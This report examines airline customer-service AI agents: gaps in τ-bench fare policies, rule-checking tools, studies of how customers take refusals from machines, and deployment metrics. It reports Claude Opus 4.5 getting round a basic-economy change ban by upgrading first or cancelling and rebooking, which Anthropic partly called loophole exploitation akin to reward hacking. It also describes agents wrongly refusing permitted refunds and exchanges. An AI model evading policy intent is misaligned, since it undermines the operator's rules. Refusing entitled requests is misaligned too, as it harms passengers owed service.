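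An agent with a perfect τ-bench score would still refuse some refunds that US rules require after long delays, because the test's airline policy differs from the law. The policy also tells the agent not to offer compensation certificates unless the customer complains and asks for one. Agents that learn from tests like this one are rewarded for not mentioning compensation until asked, but from October 2027, airlines covered by the EU's revised regulation will have to tell passengers about their right to compensation without being asked.

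Last, the invented airline has one database whose records all agree, apart from the errors that the audits found. A refund is complete as soon as it appears in the database, and nobody has to check that the money arrived. There are no travel agencies or partner airlines, and no flight has been renumbered because of a merger.

Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and the best agent kept 97% of its accuracy. But those tools timed out or returned an error, so the agent could detect the failure and try again. When Southwest's refund site matched a reused confirmation code to the wrong passenger, there was no error message, and the site rejected the claim. To test whether an agent would detect a mismatch like that, an airline would have to plant wrong records in a copy of its booking system and run the agent on them.

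## Cases that the written fare rules do not settle

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in November 2025, failed some of the airline tasks in τ²-bench by making flight changes that customers had requested when the official answer was to refuse. The test airline does not let agents change the flights on a basic economy booking. However, its policy lets any passenger move to another cabin, and it lets agents change flights for passengers in economy. The model therefore upgraded the booking first and then changed the flights.

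Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the episode as a success. In its published reasoning, the model wrote that the upgrade "would cost more money" but called it "a legitimate path within the policy". Anthropic described the solution as "insightful (and legitimate)", but added that in other settings a clever way round a restriction could count as reward hacking, in which a model meets the wording of a goal in a way its designers did not want.

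Anthropic was less enthusiastic in the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety, where it described the behaviour as exploiting loopholes against the apparent intent of the policy. The card also describes another route, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Nobody had told the model to look for such routes. Sympathy seems to have played a part. When a simulated customer had to move a trip after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Anthropic then rewrote the policy to say that the aim was to prevent any path to a change, not only a direct one. It reports that the model then stopped, but gives no figures for this.

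Researchers use the terms "loophole" and "policy gap" for places where a policy doesn't cover a case, is ambiguous or contradicts itself, so an agent can defend more than one action.

### Serving the customer or defeating the rule

The argument for the model's approach is that any passenger could have taken each step. Someone who knew the policy could have asked for the upgrade in one chat and the new flight in the next, and the agent would have had no obvious grounds to refuse either request. This is ordinary good service for someone who has to move a trip after a death, who pays the difference to economy and gets what economy passengers get. The airline does not obviously lose either, since it keeps the original fare, sells an upgrade and collects any fare difference on the new flight.

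The argument against the model is that the ban on changes would then have little effect. Basic economy is cheap because its buyers give up flexibility. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $180, an economy ticket costs $220, and a traveller has a one in five chance of needing a different flight. If the $40 upgrade is still on sale later, the traveller can buy the basic ticket and upgrade only when necessary, which costs $188 on average. A traveller who knows this has little reason to pay $220 in advance. The airline could respond by charging more for late upgrades or by raising the basic fare, and a higher basic fare would hurt passengers who never change anything. A passenger who held the same ticket and accepted a refusal would also have reason to complain.

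The system card mentions a variant that is harder to defend, in which the model moves the passenger back to the cheaper cabin after changing the flights. If the airline refunds the difference, the passenger has changed a basic economy ticket without paying for the right to do so, which looks like an evasion. The upgrade route looks like fair service if the passenger keeps the better ticket.

Whether cancelling and rebooking is acceptable depends on whether the passenger has the right to cancel. In a sample conversation in the original *τ-bench* paper, a customer who bought a basic economy ticket less than 24 hours earlier wants a different flight. The agent explains that it cannot change the ticket but can cancel it and book another, and the researchers present this as the right answer. After 24 hours, an uninsured passenger would have to buy a second ticket and might get nothing back for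 the first. Cancelling first also carries a risk that the upgrade route avoids, because the new flight may sell out before the agent can book it.

### An audit of the airline's policy

In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), Hongliu Cao of the travel technology company Amadeus audited the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench in two stages to check how often gaps in the written rules arise.

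In the initial stage, Cao went through the policy text alone, asking whether each clause covered the situation at hand, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses, and relied on unstated assumptions. A language model helped find possible problems, and a person judged them. In the later stage, Cao looked at conversations in which an agent failed a task and asked whether the agent had relied on a particular clause, whether that clause was really unclear, and whether a competent employee could have made the same decision. Cao counted a task as affected only if all three answers were yes. If the official answer broke the policy under every reading, Cao treated it as an error in the test and left the task out of the count.

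The text alone yielded 17 gaps, 15 of them in the airline policy. Cao sorts gaps into five kinds:

| Kind of gap | Example from the airline policy | Airline gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does not cover the situation | May an agent cancel and rebook when it may not change the booking? | 4 |
| A clause omits an edge case | Does a customer who complains about a delay but keeps the flight get compensation? | 5 |
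| Clauses conflict | Do the insurance terms limit who may cancel, or only who gets a refund? | 0 |
| A rule depends on something undefined | When exactly do the 24 hours after booking begin and end? | 4 |
| Nobody has said whether two permitted steps may follow each other | May an agent upgrade a passenger and then change the flight? | 2 |

The row for conflicting clauses has no entries because Cao found only one such case, and its official answer was an error.

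Five of the airline gaps also showed up in conversations, where they affected seven of the 50 tasks. Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on every task. Across the three models, the success rate was 37% on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5's rate dropped the most, from 64.5% to 32.1%, while Kimi's and Mistral's each dropped by about five points. The same model also got different results in different runs more often on the affected tasks.

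If the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have lost the least, so Cao takes GPT-5's larger drop as a sign that it was marked down for how it read the policy. That is plausible, but the numbers are small. GPT-5 succeeded in nine of its 28 runs on these tasks, and the other models' five-point drop is one or two runs. Seven of Kimi's runs failed because of tool errors or missing data, not because of the policy. Some of the other 43 tasks also have wrong answers in the key, which makes the 51% lower than it should be.

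The conversations are stronger evidence. In Task 32, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a non-stop flight and is willing to upgrade. GPT-5 and Mistral treated the upgrade as making the change possible. Kimi reasoned that the ban on changes still applied after the upgrade, and declined the request. In Task 27, three passengers have a delayed flight. The policy allows the agent to offer $50 a passenger to a customer who "wants to change or cancel", after making the change or cancellation. The official answer was to pay $150 and leave the booking unchanged, and none of the 12 runs succeeded. In one run, GPT-5 took a change to be a condition of the payment, so it changed the flights and then issued the $150. It scored zero because the answer key had the old flights.

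### Opposite official answers

Two of the correct answers in τ²-bench also relied on conflicting readings of the same clause about changing cabin. In Task 32, the correct answer was to upgrade the customer and then change the flight. In Task 45, a customer with a basic economy ticket and a family emergency asks for a refund, then a new date, then insurance, and the correct answer was to refuse everything. GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade once in Task 45 and lost the point for it.

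Sierra revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks for τ³-bench, including all seven that Cao lists, but left the policy unchanged. The simulated customer in Task 32 now asks for the upgrade and then the change, and the one in Task 45 refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Cao says the two tasks give opposite answers to one question, which describes the earlier version well. In the revised version the answers are compatible, because any agent must refuse a change that depends on an upgrade the customer won't buy. It is still unclear from the policy whether an agent may suggest the upgrade to a customer who has not mentioned it.

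Sierra reversed the official answer to Task 27, so that a customer who does not want to change or cancel gets no certificate. The written rule is the same, but such a customer with a real delay would have received $150 under the original reading and nothing under the new one.

### Why airline rules leave more gaps than a shop's

In the retail test, almost every rule depends on the status of the order. A customer can cancel an order while it is "pending" and return it once it is "delivered". Airline rules depend on several properties of the booking, and one property can affect rules on different subjects. The cabin, for example, helps decide whether a passenger may change flights, cancel, check bags for free or receive compensation, so an agent that changes the cabin can affect all four.

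The airline tools also check less than the retail tools. After an agent modifies a retail order, the order's status changes and the tools reject any further change. An airline booking keeps its status after a change, so the agent can act on it again. Cao counted 32 checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools, although the airline policy has nearly twice as many conditional clauses. The policy states twice that the tools do not check whether a passenger qualifies. Sierra's researchers designed the tools this way on purpose. According to the *τ-bench* paper, the airline agent itself has to enter the number of bags to charge for, which resembles "the freedom given real-world agents".

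Cao found two gaps in the retail policy, but the tools closed both, and neither gap affected any of the 114 retail tasks. The airline has both more complicated rules and weaker tools, so comparing it with retail cannot show which matters more, as Cao acknowledges.

Written retail policies also have gaps. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Google Cloud, examines tasks that four strong models kept failing and traces some of the failures to the written policy. In one task, a customer has received a broken chair and wants an identical one. The policy allows an exchange only for a different version of the same product, so an agent that follows it literally refuses. The official answer is to send the chair. Checks in the tools can block a forbidden exchange, but they don't help here because they can't make an agent offer a permitted one.

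### Writing the rule more clearly

For four of the five gaps that affected tasks, Cao proposes a one- or two-sentence clarification. The one for the upgrade route would tell agents not to propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This instruction fits the official answers to Tasks 32 and 45, but Cao did not rerun the models to test it.

The proposed sentence is clear, but it is a poor rule for passengers. Someone who has read about the trick online gets a new flight, while someone with the same ticket and the same emergency who hasn't is refused. An airline could write an equally clear rule that treats them alike, either by telling every basic economy passenger what an upgrade costs and allows, or by barring changes on any ticket first sold as basic economy.

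The best evidence that clearer policy text helps comes from Choi and colleagues, who wrote a clarification for each gap they had found and built new tasks around it, 21 of them for the airline. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1% of these airline tasks with the original policy and 90% with the clarifications. With the clarifications, it solved 87% of the tasks on all four attempts. The clarifications covered the same points that the tasks tested, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would handle gaps that nobody has noticed. Finding gaps is harder than clarifying them, but Cao's audit suggests that much of that work can be done before launch, since all 17 gaps were visible in the text.

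### Putting the rule into the tool

An airline can also take the decision away from the language model. Its engineers write a check, a short program that runs whenever the agent tries to use a tool and blocks the action if it breaks a rule. The cancellation rule in τ²-bench might look like this:

```
def check_cancellation(booking, reason, now):
    if booking.any_segment_flown:
        return "transfer"
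    if now - booking.created_at <= timedelta(hours=24):
        return "allow"
    if booking.cancelled_by_airline:
        return "allow"
    if booking.cabin == "business":
        return "allow"
    if booking.has_insurance and reason in {"health", "weather"}:
        return "allow"
    return "refuse"
```

The program checks each condition in order and stops at the first that applies. The same booking and reason always produce the same answer, however the passenger phrases the request.

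Such checks work well for rules that depend on stored facts. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM (2025) used language models to turn the τ-bench airline policy into checks automatically. On the 22 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, the checks raised the agent's average success rate from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50%. Showing the agent the policy again before every action raised that share only to 27.3%.

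In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four checks by hand. These raised GPT-4o mini's success on the 50 airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers ran the GPT-5.2 test only once. Almost all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the check on cancellations, which blocked 161 attempts, all correctly. When a customer lied about when they booked, agents without the check solved the task in at most one run out of 16, and agents with it succeeded in all 16, because the check reads the date from the booking. Similar checks brought no improvement in retail, where the tools already enforce the rules.

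A faulty check consistently refuses valid requests. Reddy and colleagues' check on baggage blocked 42 changes, 40 of them correct. Translating a policy into rules automatically produces worse mistakes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the airline policy and found that 37% of the candidates could not work as written. One turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool, including the two that look up who the customer is, so no conversation could have got past its first step. After the program repaired or removed the defective rules, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The number that complied with it fell only from 119 to 113, which suggests that the checks blocked little legitimate work.

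### What a check cannot decide

Whoever writes the check must settle questions that the policy left open. The line about business class uses the passenger's current cabin, so someone who bought basic economy could pay to upgrade to business, then cancel, and might get the whole amount back. To prevent this, the program must look up the cabin the passenger originally bought. The line about flown segments is similarly unclear when a passenger has taken the outbound flight and wants to cancel the return. Mistral treated the return flight as impossible to cancel in one run and offered to cancel it in another.

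A program that checks each action separately can also miss their combined effect. It may approve an upgrade from basic economy and then a change to the resulting economy booking, which gives the passenger a change that the airline may have meant to forbid. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a paper on automated decisions in regulated fields such as insurance, describes the general problem of a process that passes every individual check but still breaks the policy. The airline could store the original fare type with the booking, but it would first have to decide that the original fare still matters after an upgrade.

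The reason for cancelling is harder still because it comes from the passenger, while everything else in the program above comes from the airline's records. A message such as "Dad passed away on Tuesday" has to be matched to one of the permitted categories. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticises a published airline policy whose checks search the conversation for words on a list, which makes them "brittle to paraphrase". A language model would understand the message, but the answer would then depend on the model's judgement again. It is also unclear whether a father's death is a "health" reason when the passenger is well. For a passenger without insurance, the reason makes no difference to the program's answer.

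Delta's policy covers bereavement, and an airline can add such a rule to the program's check. The program can confirm that the passenger has sent a death certificate and named a relationship on the list. It cannot judge whether an aunt who raised the passenger counts as a close relative, or whether to waive the fee for someone whose relative is dying but still alive. Reddy and colleagues say their method does not cover rules that need legal interpretation or human judgement. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which turns policies into machine-checked rules, covers only the part of each τ²-bench policy that tools can enforce. The model or a member of staff has to decide the remaining cases.

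Checks also protect the airline much better than the passenger. They run only when the agent tries to act, so an agent that wrongly refuses never triggers one. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tries to address it with a separate program that tracks each open request and guides the agent through the steps the policy requires. An airline could also require the agent to run the eligibility check before every refusal, so that a passenger who booked 20 hours ago would not be refused because the agent skipped the check.

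Even then, the answer a passenger gets reflects only the rules written into the check. *Policy Walkthrough*, a published demonstration of such checks, includes one that blocks a cancellation if the booking has no insurance and the passenger is not a gold member. On its own, this check would block even someone who booked an hour ago. The agent then gives the passenger a prewritten explanation that suggests they consider buying insurance.

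### Learning from corrected cases

Choi and colleagues designed PolicyBank to let an agent learn what the airline intended by its policy. The system keeps a separate note for each thing the agent can do, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each note lists when the rule applies, what to verify and who qualifies. Before launch, a developer runs the agent on test cases and, when it makes a mistake, explains what it should have done. Another language model then decides whether the mistake came from the agent or from a misleading policy, and rewrites the note if the policy was the cause.

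On the 21 airline tasks built around gaps in the rules, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 1% to 74% with explanations, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 30% to 72%. When developers told Gemini only that it had failed, it reached 31% and solved no task on all four attempts. With explanations, it solved 48% of tasks on all four attempts, compared with 87% when it had clarifications written by people. The test also made learning easier, because each set of new tasks came straight after the corrected case it resembled.

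Under the policy, insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, and the agent refused an insured passenger who had a different reason. After a correction, it began to accept almost any reason and wrongly allowed a passenger to cancel by choice. After another correction, it settled on a distinction between unforeseen events and voluntary ones. In live service, an overcorrection like this would have affected every insured passenger who contacted the airline between the two corrections.

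Corrections also help only if the person giving them knows the right answer. Choi and colleagues took the test's original answers as the airline's real intentions, but Cao regards the original answer in that same insurance case as an error that no reading of the policy supports. On compensation for delays, PolicyBank's agents learned to pay passengers who keep their booking, an answer that Sierra later reversed. The experiment shows that an agent can learn an unwritten rule from examples, but an airline has to know the rule before it can correct the agent.

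In all three examples Choi and colleagues give, the written policy made the agent too strict. The agent refused an insured passenger, withheld compensation for a delay and would not replace a broken chair. Their developers knew the right answers and flagged each refusal, but passengers seldom report wrongful refusals.

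## Experiments on how customers take a refusal from a machine

Whether a passenger disputes a wrongful refusal may depend partly on whether it came from a person or a program. Marketing researchers have studied this by giving people the same bad news from either a person or a machine. Their results conflict, but companies often hear them summarized as showing that a machine should deliver bad news.

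### The same bad news from two messengers

The best-known studies are by Gizem Yalcin and three colleagues, who published the work in the Journal of Marketing Research in 2022. Yalcin's doctoral thesis, *Consumers in the Age of AI*, reports ten of the studies. In most of them, participants learned that either an algorithm or an employee at a company had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a membership. They then rated the company.

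Accepted applicants thought better of the company if a person had made the decision. Rejected applicants rated it about the same either way, according to *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, the researchers' summary for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review. Most of the managers the researchers asked beforehand had expected customers to resent a rejection by an algorithm and not to care who accepted them. The summary gives no effect sizes. The thesis makes a slightly weaker claim, that the difference between algorithm and human was "mitigated" after an unfavourable decision, so a small difference may have remained.

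Stefano Puntoni, one of the co-authors, attributes the pattern to self-esteem in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* People like to think they earned a favorable decision, which is easier if a person judged them. After a refusal, they blame the decision-maker, accusing humans of bias and algorithms of ignoring what is special about them. This explanation fits a passenger who asks for a waiver because of a family emergency better than one told that a $180 ticket is non-refundable, since that rule applies to everyone with the same ticket.

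In *Bad News?* (2023), Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek found that people who received a worse offer than they expected were more satisfied, and more likely to buy, if an AI made the offer than if a human did. When the offer was better than expected, people responded more warmly to a human. The cases included concert tickets and ride-hailing prices, according to WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*. The researchers think people see weaker intentions behind a machine's offer, so they don't punish it for greed or reward it for kindness.

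Based on these results, Kim recommended using an AI representative for cancellations, delays, rejections and service failures, as quoted in the press release *Bad News?* (Stone, 2022). The same advice appears in University of Technology Sydney's *How can marketers deliver better customer experiences in 2026?* But the experiments tested offers, and a customer who dislikes the price of a concert ticket can keep their money, whereas an airline that refuses a refund already has the passenger's money.

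Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues (2025) report contrasting results from three newer experiments on rejected service applications, in *AI Service Rejection and its Impact on Customer Satisfaction*. Customers were generally less satisfied when rejected by an AI than by a human, because they blamed the AI more. The gap closed when they thought the rejection had a moral basis.

Customers took bad news from a machine better in one line of research, about equally in another and worse in a third. The results may differ because people's suspicions depend on the situation. Someone who gets a poor price suspects greed, and a machine seems less greedy than a salesperson. When an application fails, the applicant suspects that nobody looked at it properly, and this may seem more likely if a machine made the decision. A refused refund could raise both suspicions, since the airline profits from refusing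 and the passenger may think their circumstances were ignored.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 effect sizes from 95 articles with 82,751 participants and found that customers on average respond less favourably to AI agents. A related analysis of 48 articles, *A Meta-Analysis of Customer Reactions to AI Agent Implementation*, also found a negative average and lists the outcome of the interaction among the factors that change it. The average may not hold for refusals, because it also includes product recommendations and successful service.

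*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) is larger still, covering 327 studies and 281,954 participants. Roschk told Aalborg University that people remain crucial when a situation calls for empathy, spontaneity and awareness of what is going on. The data run from 2000 to 2023, so most predate chatbots built on language models.

### Ten cents or nothing

In most of these experiments, people reported how they felt. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), a University College Dublin study, instead measured what people did with real money. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal, with both getting nothing if it is rejected.

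The researchers recruited 630 people online and analysed the answers of 626. They told some participants that the other player was a person and the rest that it was a recently developed AI. All participants then saw the same proposal to split $1, with 90 cents for the other player and 10 cents for them. Of those told the other player was a person, 37.5% accepted (118 of 315), compared with 49.2% (153 of 311) of those told it was an AI. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 19 percentage points.

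The researchers think that people expect an AI to reason coolly and then reason that way themselves. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as that people don't expect a machine to follow norms of fairness. About half the participants still gave up 10 cents rather than accept the AI's offer, so believing that machines have no selfish motives does not make everyone accept an unfair result.

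An earlier study, *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024), found no such gap. People generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, though they were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. This matters for airlines because passengers know that the airline, not the chatbot, keeps the fare when a refund is refused.

If the Dublin result holds for refunds, telling passengers that they are talking to an AI, as the EU's AI Act requires, could have the awkward side effect of making them less likely to argue. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, customers who are not told react as if a person had decided.

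### Angry customers and a chatbot called Jamie

Many airlines give their chatbot a name and a friendly manner. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues tested how customers who are already angry respond to a human-like chatbot compared with a plain one. They did not compare chatbots with people.

They began with records of 461,689 chats from a mobile phone company in one European country, held between September 2016 and August 2017. The company's chatbot appeared as a cartoon young woman with a name, a biography, and likes and dislikes. The researchers counted how often customers used the name, as a sign that they were treating the chatbot like a person, and used software to measure the share of angry words in each chat. In chats with angry words, customers who used the name more gave lower ratings, but in chats without any, using the name was not significantly related to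 ratings. Only 7.5% of chats were rated. Because customers chose whether to use the name, this part of the study shows only a correlation.

The experiments are better evidence of cause. Participants recruited online read a story about trouble with a camera they needed for a trip, then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who in most versions had a face and said "I". The angrier version of the story added delays, time on hold and being passed from one employee to another. These were the average scores from participants who read the angrier version:

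| What participants rated | Participants in the experiment | Plain chatbot | Human-like chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 1 to 5 stars | 197 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company, 1 to 7 | 365 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Willingness to buy, 1 to 7 | 171 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

In the satisfaction and buying experiments, the human-like chatbot made no significant difference to participants who read the calmer story. In the experiment on opinions of the company, everybody read the angry story, and the gap disappeared if the chatbot solved the problem. Several of the results are only just statistically significant, so they need repeating. The calmer story in the satisfaction experiment also wasn't very calm. In a pretest, people rated how angry they expected it to make them at 5.46 on a 7-point scale, against 6.06 for the angry story.

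The researchers attribute the harm from Jamie's human-like design to disappointment. Before the chat, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot (5.50 against 4.94 on a 7-point scale), but afterwards they rated the two about equally. In the last experiment, some of the 302 participants first read a warning that ended "please don't get your hopes too high". Jamie disappointed these participants no more than the plain chatbot did, and the harm faded.

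Sadness had the opposite effect. When the researchers rewrote the story to make people sad, participants gave the human-like chatbot 2.53 stars and the plain one 1.90. An airline whose chatbot treats every passenger in the same manner will therefore have trouble suiting both a passenger whose flight it has just cancelled and one who is cancelling because of a death.

Later work mostly agrees with Crolic and colleagues about bad service. *Falling out with AI-buddies* reports four studies in which presenting an AI assistant as a partner instead of a servant backfired when the service failed. In a meta-analysis, *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of a human-like presence weaken rather than reverse in emotionally charged encounters. Garvey and colleagues give similar advice, but their reason is that a more human-like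 AI seems to have stronger intentions and so gets more blame for a bad offer.

### Fewer complaints, with the same errors

These findings don't, on their own, justify having a plain chatbot deliver an airline's refusals. The evidence that passengers resent such refusals less is mixed, and even solid evidence would only show how passengers feel about a refusal, not whether it was correct.

In the dollar game, accepting a poor offer makes sense because a player who rejects it gets nothing. A passenger whose US flight is cancelled is in a different position, though an airline chatbot's offer of a $100 travel credit may look similar. If they turn down the credit and the replacement flight, they get the whole fare back. Someone who reasons that a machine has no motive to cheat them, and that $100 is better than nothing, would be right in the game but could lose a $350 fare by accepting the chatbot's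 offer.

If the gap in the Dublin game carried over exactly to airline refunds, which no experiment has shown, about 117 more of every 1,000 passengers wrongly refused a $350 refund would accept the refusal from an AI than from an employee. Together, those 117 would lose about $41,000. If the refusals were correct, the same 117 people would avoid a pointless argument. Whether passengers benefit from accepting a chatbot's refusals more readily depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which satisfaction scores don't measure.

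In University of Kentucky's *AI Bot vs. Live Agent*, Garvey describes a "blind spot" that could let an AI "get away with an offer that we would not accept from a human". Stone's press release recommends AI for rejections, then a few paragraphs later raises the ethical question of whether companies should use it to get past customers' resistance to poor offers.

Customers may also be more forgiving of a machine once an error comes to light. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (American Marketing Association, 2021) found that people forgive a company's mistakes more readily when an algorithm makes them than when human staff do. An airline whose chatbot wrongly refuses refunds could then face less anger both at the time and after the mistake becomes public.

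No participant in these experiments could appeal a refusal the way a passenger can. The researchers measured satisfaction, blame, opinions of the company and willingness to buy, and the closest thing to an appeal was the choice to reject 10 cents. People may plausibly contest a machine's refusal less often than a person's, but an airline can't estimate the rate from these experiments.

The thesis *Consumers in the Age of AI* reports two experiments on legal disputes. People trusted algorithmic judges less than human ones and were less inclined to go to court if an algorithm would decide, especially in emotionally complicated cases, though they saw algorithms as faster and cheaper. The experiments measured only stated intentions, and going to court is a bigger step than appealing in a chat window. Still, if an airline sends appeals against its chatbot's refusals back to the same chatbot, some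 passengers with good claims may not appeal.

### Giving reasons and offering a person

Explanations made little difference in two experiments. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), 478 participants dealt with an AI that sometimes declined to answer questions. The researchers varied how often it declined and whether it said why. Neither significantly affected how confident the AI seemed (p = 0.28 in both cases). In the bargaining study by Ozkes and colleagues, people behaved much the same whether or not the researchers had explained the algorithm.

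These experiments didn't test the main benefit an explanation could have for a passenger, which is giving them something to check. A passenger told "Your ticket is non-refundable" has nothing to dispute. If the chatbot says "You booked more than 24 hours ago, you have no insurance and your flight is operating as scheduled", the passenger can reply that the airline moved the flight by five hours last week. The dollar game involved no such facts, and an AI that can't answer a question isn't withholding anything the person has a right to.

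A better experiment would refuse some participants correctly and others wrongly, and count the appeals from each group. A useful explanation should raise appeals among people who were wrongly refused and lower them among the rest, whereas one that lowers appeals in both groups only makes people more likely to accept a refusal, whether or not it is correct.

There is even less evidence on offering customers a person to talk to. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that passive human oversight did little to improve customers' reactions when an algorithm accepted them. Although this finding concerns acceptances, not refusals, it suggests that a line such as "our team monitors this chat" would matter little to customers. Such a line doesn't promise a review by an employee who can overturn the decision.

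Crolic and colleagues included a handover in their chats but didn't test its effect. When the chatbot didn't solve the problem, the chat ended with a message that a service representative would contact the customer. Participants in that group rated the company 4.68 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.36 for those whose problem the chatbot had solved. The promise of contact evidently didn't make up for the unsolved problem. But everyone whose problem went unsolved received that promise, so the experiment can't show whether it was better than nothing.

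### Participants with a flight to catch

The participants had little to lose. Those in the camera studies imagined a broken or unavailable camera, and those in the Dublin game stood to gain 10 cents, which the researchers considered a meaningful bonus for such a short task. Larger sums could change the result in either direction. A passenger who is owed $1,200 may fight any refusal, which would narrow the gap between machine and person. A passenger stuck at an airport at midnight with children may accept whatever the chatbot offers.

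The conversations were also limited. The Dublin participants saw a single fixed proposal and could not talk with the supposed AI, and Jamie asked most of its questions through drop-down menus. The phone company's customers were real, but their chatbot dates from 2016 and 2017. An AI agent built on a current language model can answer objections, reword a rule or reverse a refusal, and any of these could affect whether a passenger persists.

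An airline could test how passengers respond to a refusal from a machine by running an experiment on its own refund requests. It would randomly assign refused passengers to receive the decision from a chatbot or an employee, with the same reasons, and count how many in each group appeal. Afterwards someone would recheck every refusal, and the airline would pay passengers who were wrongly refused, including those who never complained.

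## What airline deployments, surveys and complaint figures show

Airlines and their technology suppliers publish many figures about chatbots, mostly on how many conversations the software handles and how few reach an employee. These figures are weak evidence of whether passengers got the right answer on refunds.

### What the systems do with a refund request

Air India's AI.g mainly gives information. The airline's *AI Agent capabilities* lists checking a flight's status, confirming a baggage allowance and downloading a boarding pass, in Hindi, English, French or German. The airline's listing in Apple's app store mentions rebooking and refunds only as subjects AI.g can answer questions about.

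Air India's suppliers differ on how far the airline has automated refunds. Salesforce (2025), which sells Air India a separate AI system, wrote in April 2025 that refund requests had often gone back and forth between the contact centre, the refunds team and the customer, and that customers "now benefit from faster resolutions". Ten months later, Microsoft described AI agents for refund processing as a trial that could cut the time from weeks to hours. The two companies may mean different systems, but a passenger in early 2026 shouldn't have expected AI.g to pay a refund.

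Ryanair's chatbot, Molli, answers questions about refunds, bookings, baggage and disruptions, according to *Transforming customer service with agentic AI and Amazon Nova at Ryanair*, by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. AWS doesn't mention Molli paying refunds. Ryanair tells passengers to claim refunds for cancelled or long-delayed flights through a link in an email or through their booking on its website. Molli works at all hours, and employees answer chats during set hours every day, according to Ryanair's *Contact Us* page, which also lists a phone number.

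A chatbot that relies only on Ryanair's *Contact Us* could wrongly refuse a refund. *Contact Us* says that no cash or voucher is due if a flight "has operated or is due to operate", unless Article 10 of the airline's conditions applies. If a flight leaves six hours late and a passenger decides to stay at home, the flight has operated, but EU law entitles the passenger to a refund, and Ryanair's own refund instructions include delays of over five hours. Article 10 presumably covers this case, but the chatbot could leave out that exception.

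Delta says Delta Concierge can cancel bookings, request refunds, explain disruptions and help passengers rebook. Under Delta's terms of use in November 2025, a customer who needs more help goes from Concierge to a second program, the "virtual assistant", where they can speak to a reservations specialist. The same terms warn that answers may be inaccurate, tell customers not to rely on them and disclaim liability for mistakes. These terms are awkward now that Concierge can cancel flights, because passengers deciding whether to cancel have to rely on what it tells them about the refund.

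Lufthansa has at least 16 AI agents, whose tasks include refunds, according to *16+ Million AI Conversations Yearly With Self-Service AI Agent* by Cognigy, the airline's supplier. Employees presumably still do part of the work, since the airline plans to automate rebooking, refunds and claims from start to finish between 2026 and 2028, according to CCW's *Customer Service Transformation at the Lufthansa Group*. When employees take over a case, they receive an AI-written summary of it.

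United's automated phone line can check a flight's status, rebook the caller and show meal and hotel vouchers on their screen. *United Airlines Fixes One Of The Most Annoying Parts* (Klint, 2026) reports from an internal memo that employees can now see which steps a caller completed before the transfer, whereas callers previously had to start again. American Airlines' app lets passengers rebook and collect vouchers through a guided menu, not a chatbot. The airline's *Turning disruptions into decisions* (2026) doesn't mention refunds, although a passenger whose US flight is cancelled can choose one instead of rebooking.

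### How giving up counts as success

Containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a human employee. It depends partly on which customers use the chatbot. According to Microsoft, about half of Air India's customers choose AI.g first and half prefer a person. If both groups get in touch equally often, and 3% of AI.g's queries go on to an employee, software alone handles about 48 or 49 of every 100 contacts, far fewer than the headline figure of 97%.

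The 97% figure has also been stable. Microsoft's *Air India elevates customer support while saving money with Azure AI* (2024) gave the same share for the chatbot's first year or so. Another Microsoft page gives 93%, with 20,000 questions a day. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference or say whether chats that passengers close in annoyance count as successes.

A chatbot can raise its containment rate without helping anyone. Imagine 1,000 passengers who ask about refunds, before and after the airline moves the "speak to an agent" button to a place where fewer people find it:

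| What happens | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger gets the right answer from the chatbot | 700 | 700 |
| Passenger gives up | 100 | 200 |
| Passenger reaches an employee | 200 | 100 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 90% |

The chatbot gives exactly as many right answers as before. The airline needs fewer employees, and 100 more people go away without help.

AWS reports that customers often abandoned Ryanair's previous chatbot in frustration and then contacted the airline through other channels. Unless an operator links those later contacts to the original chat, the abandoned chat looks contained and the phone call that follows looks like a new request.

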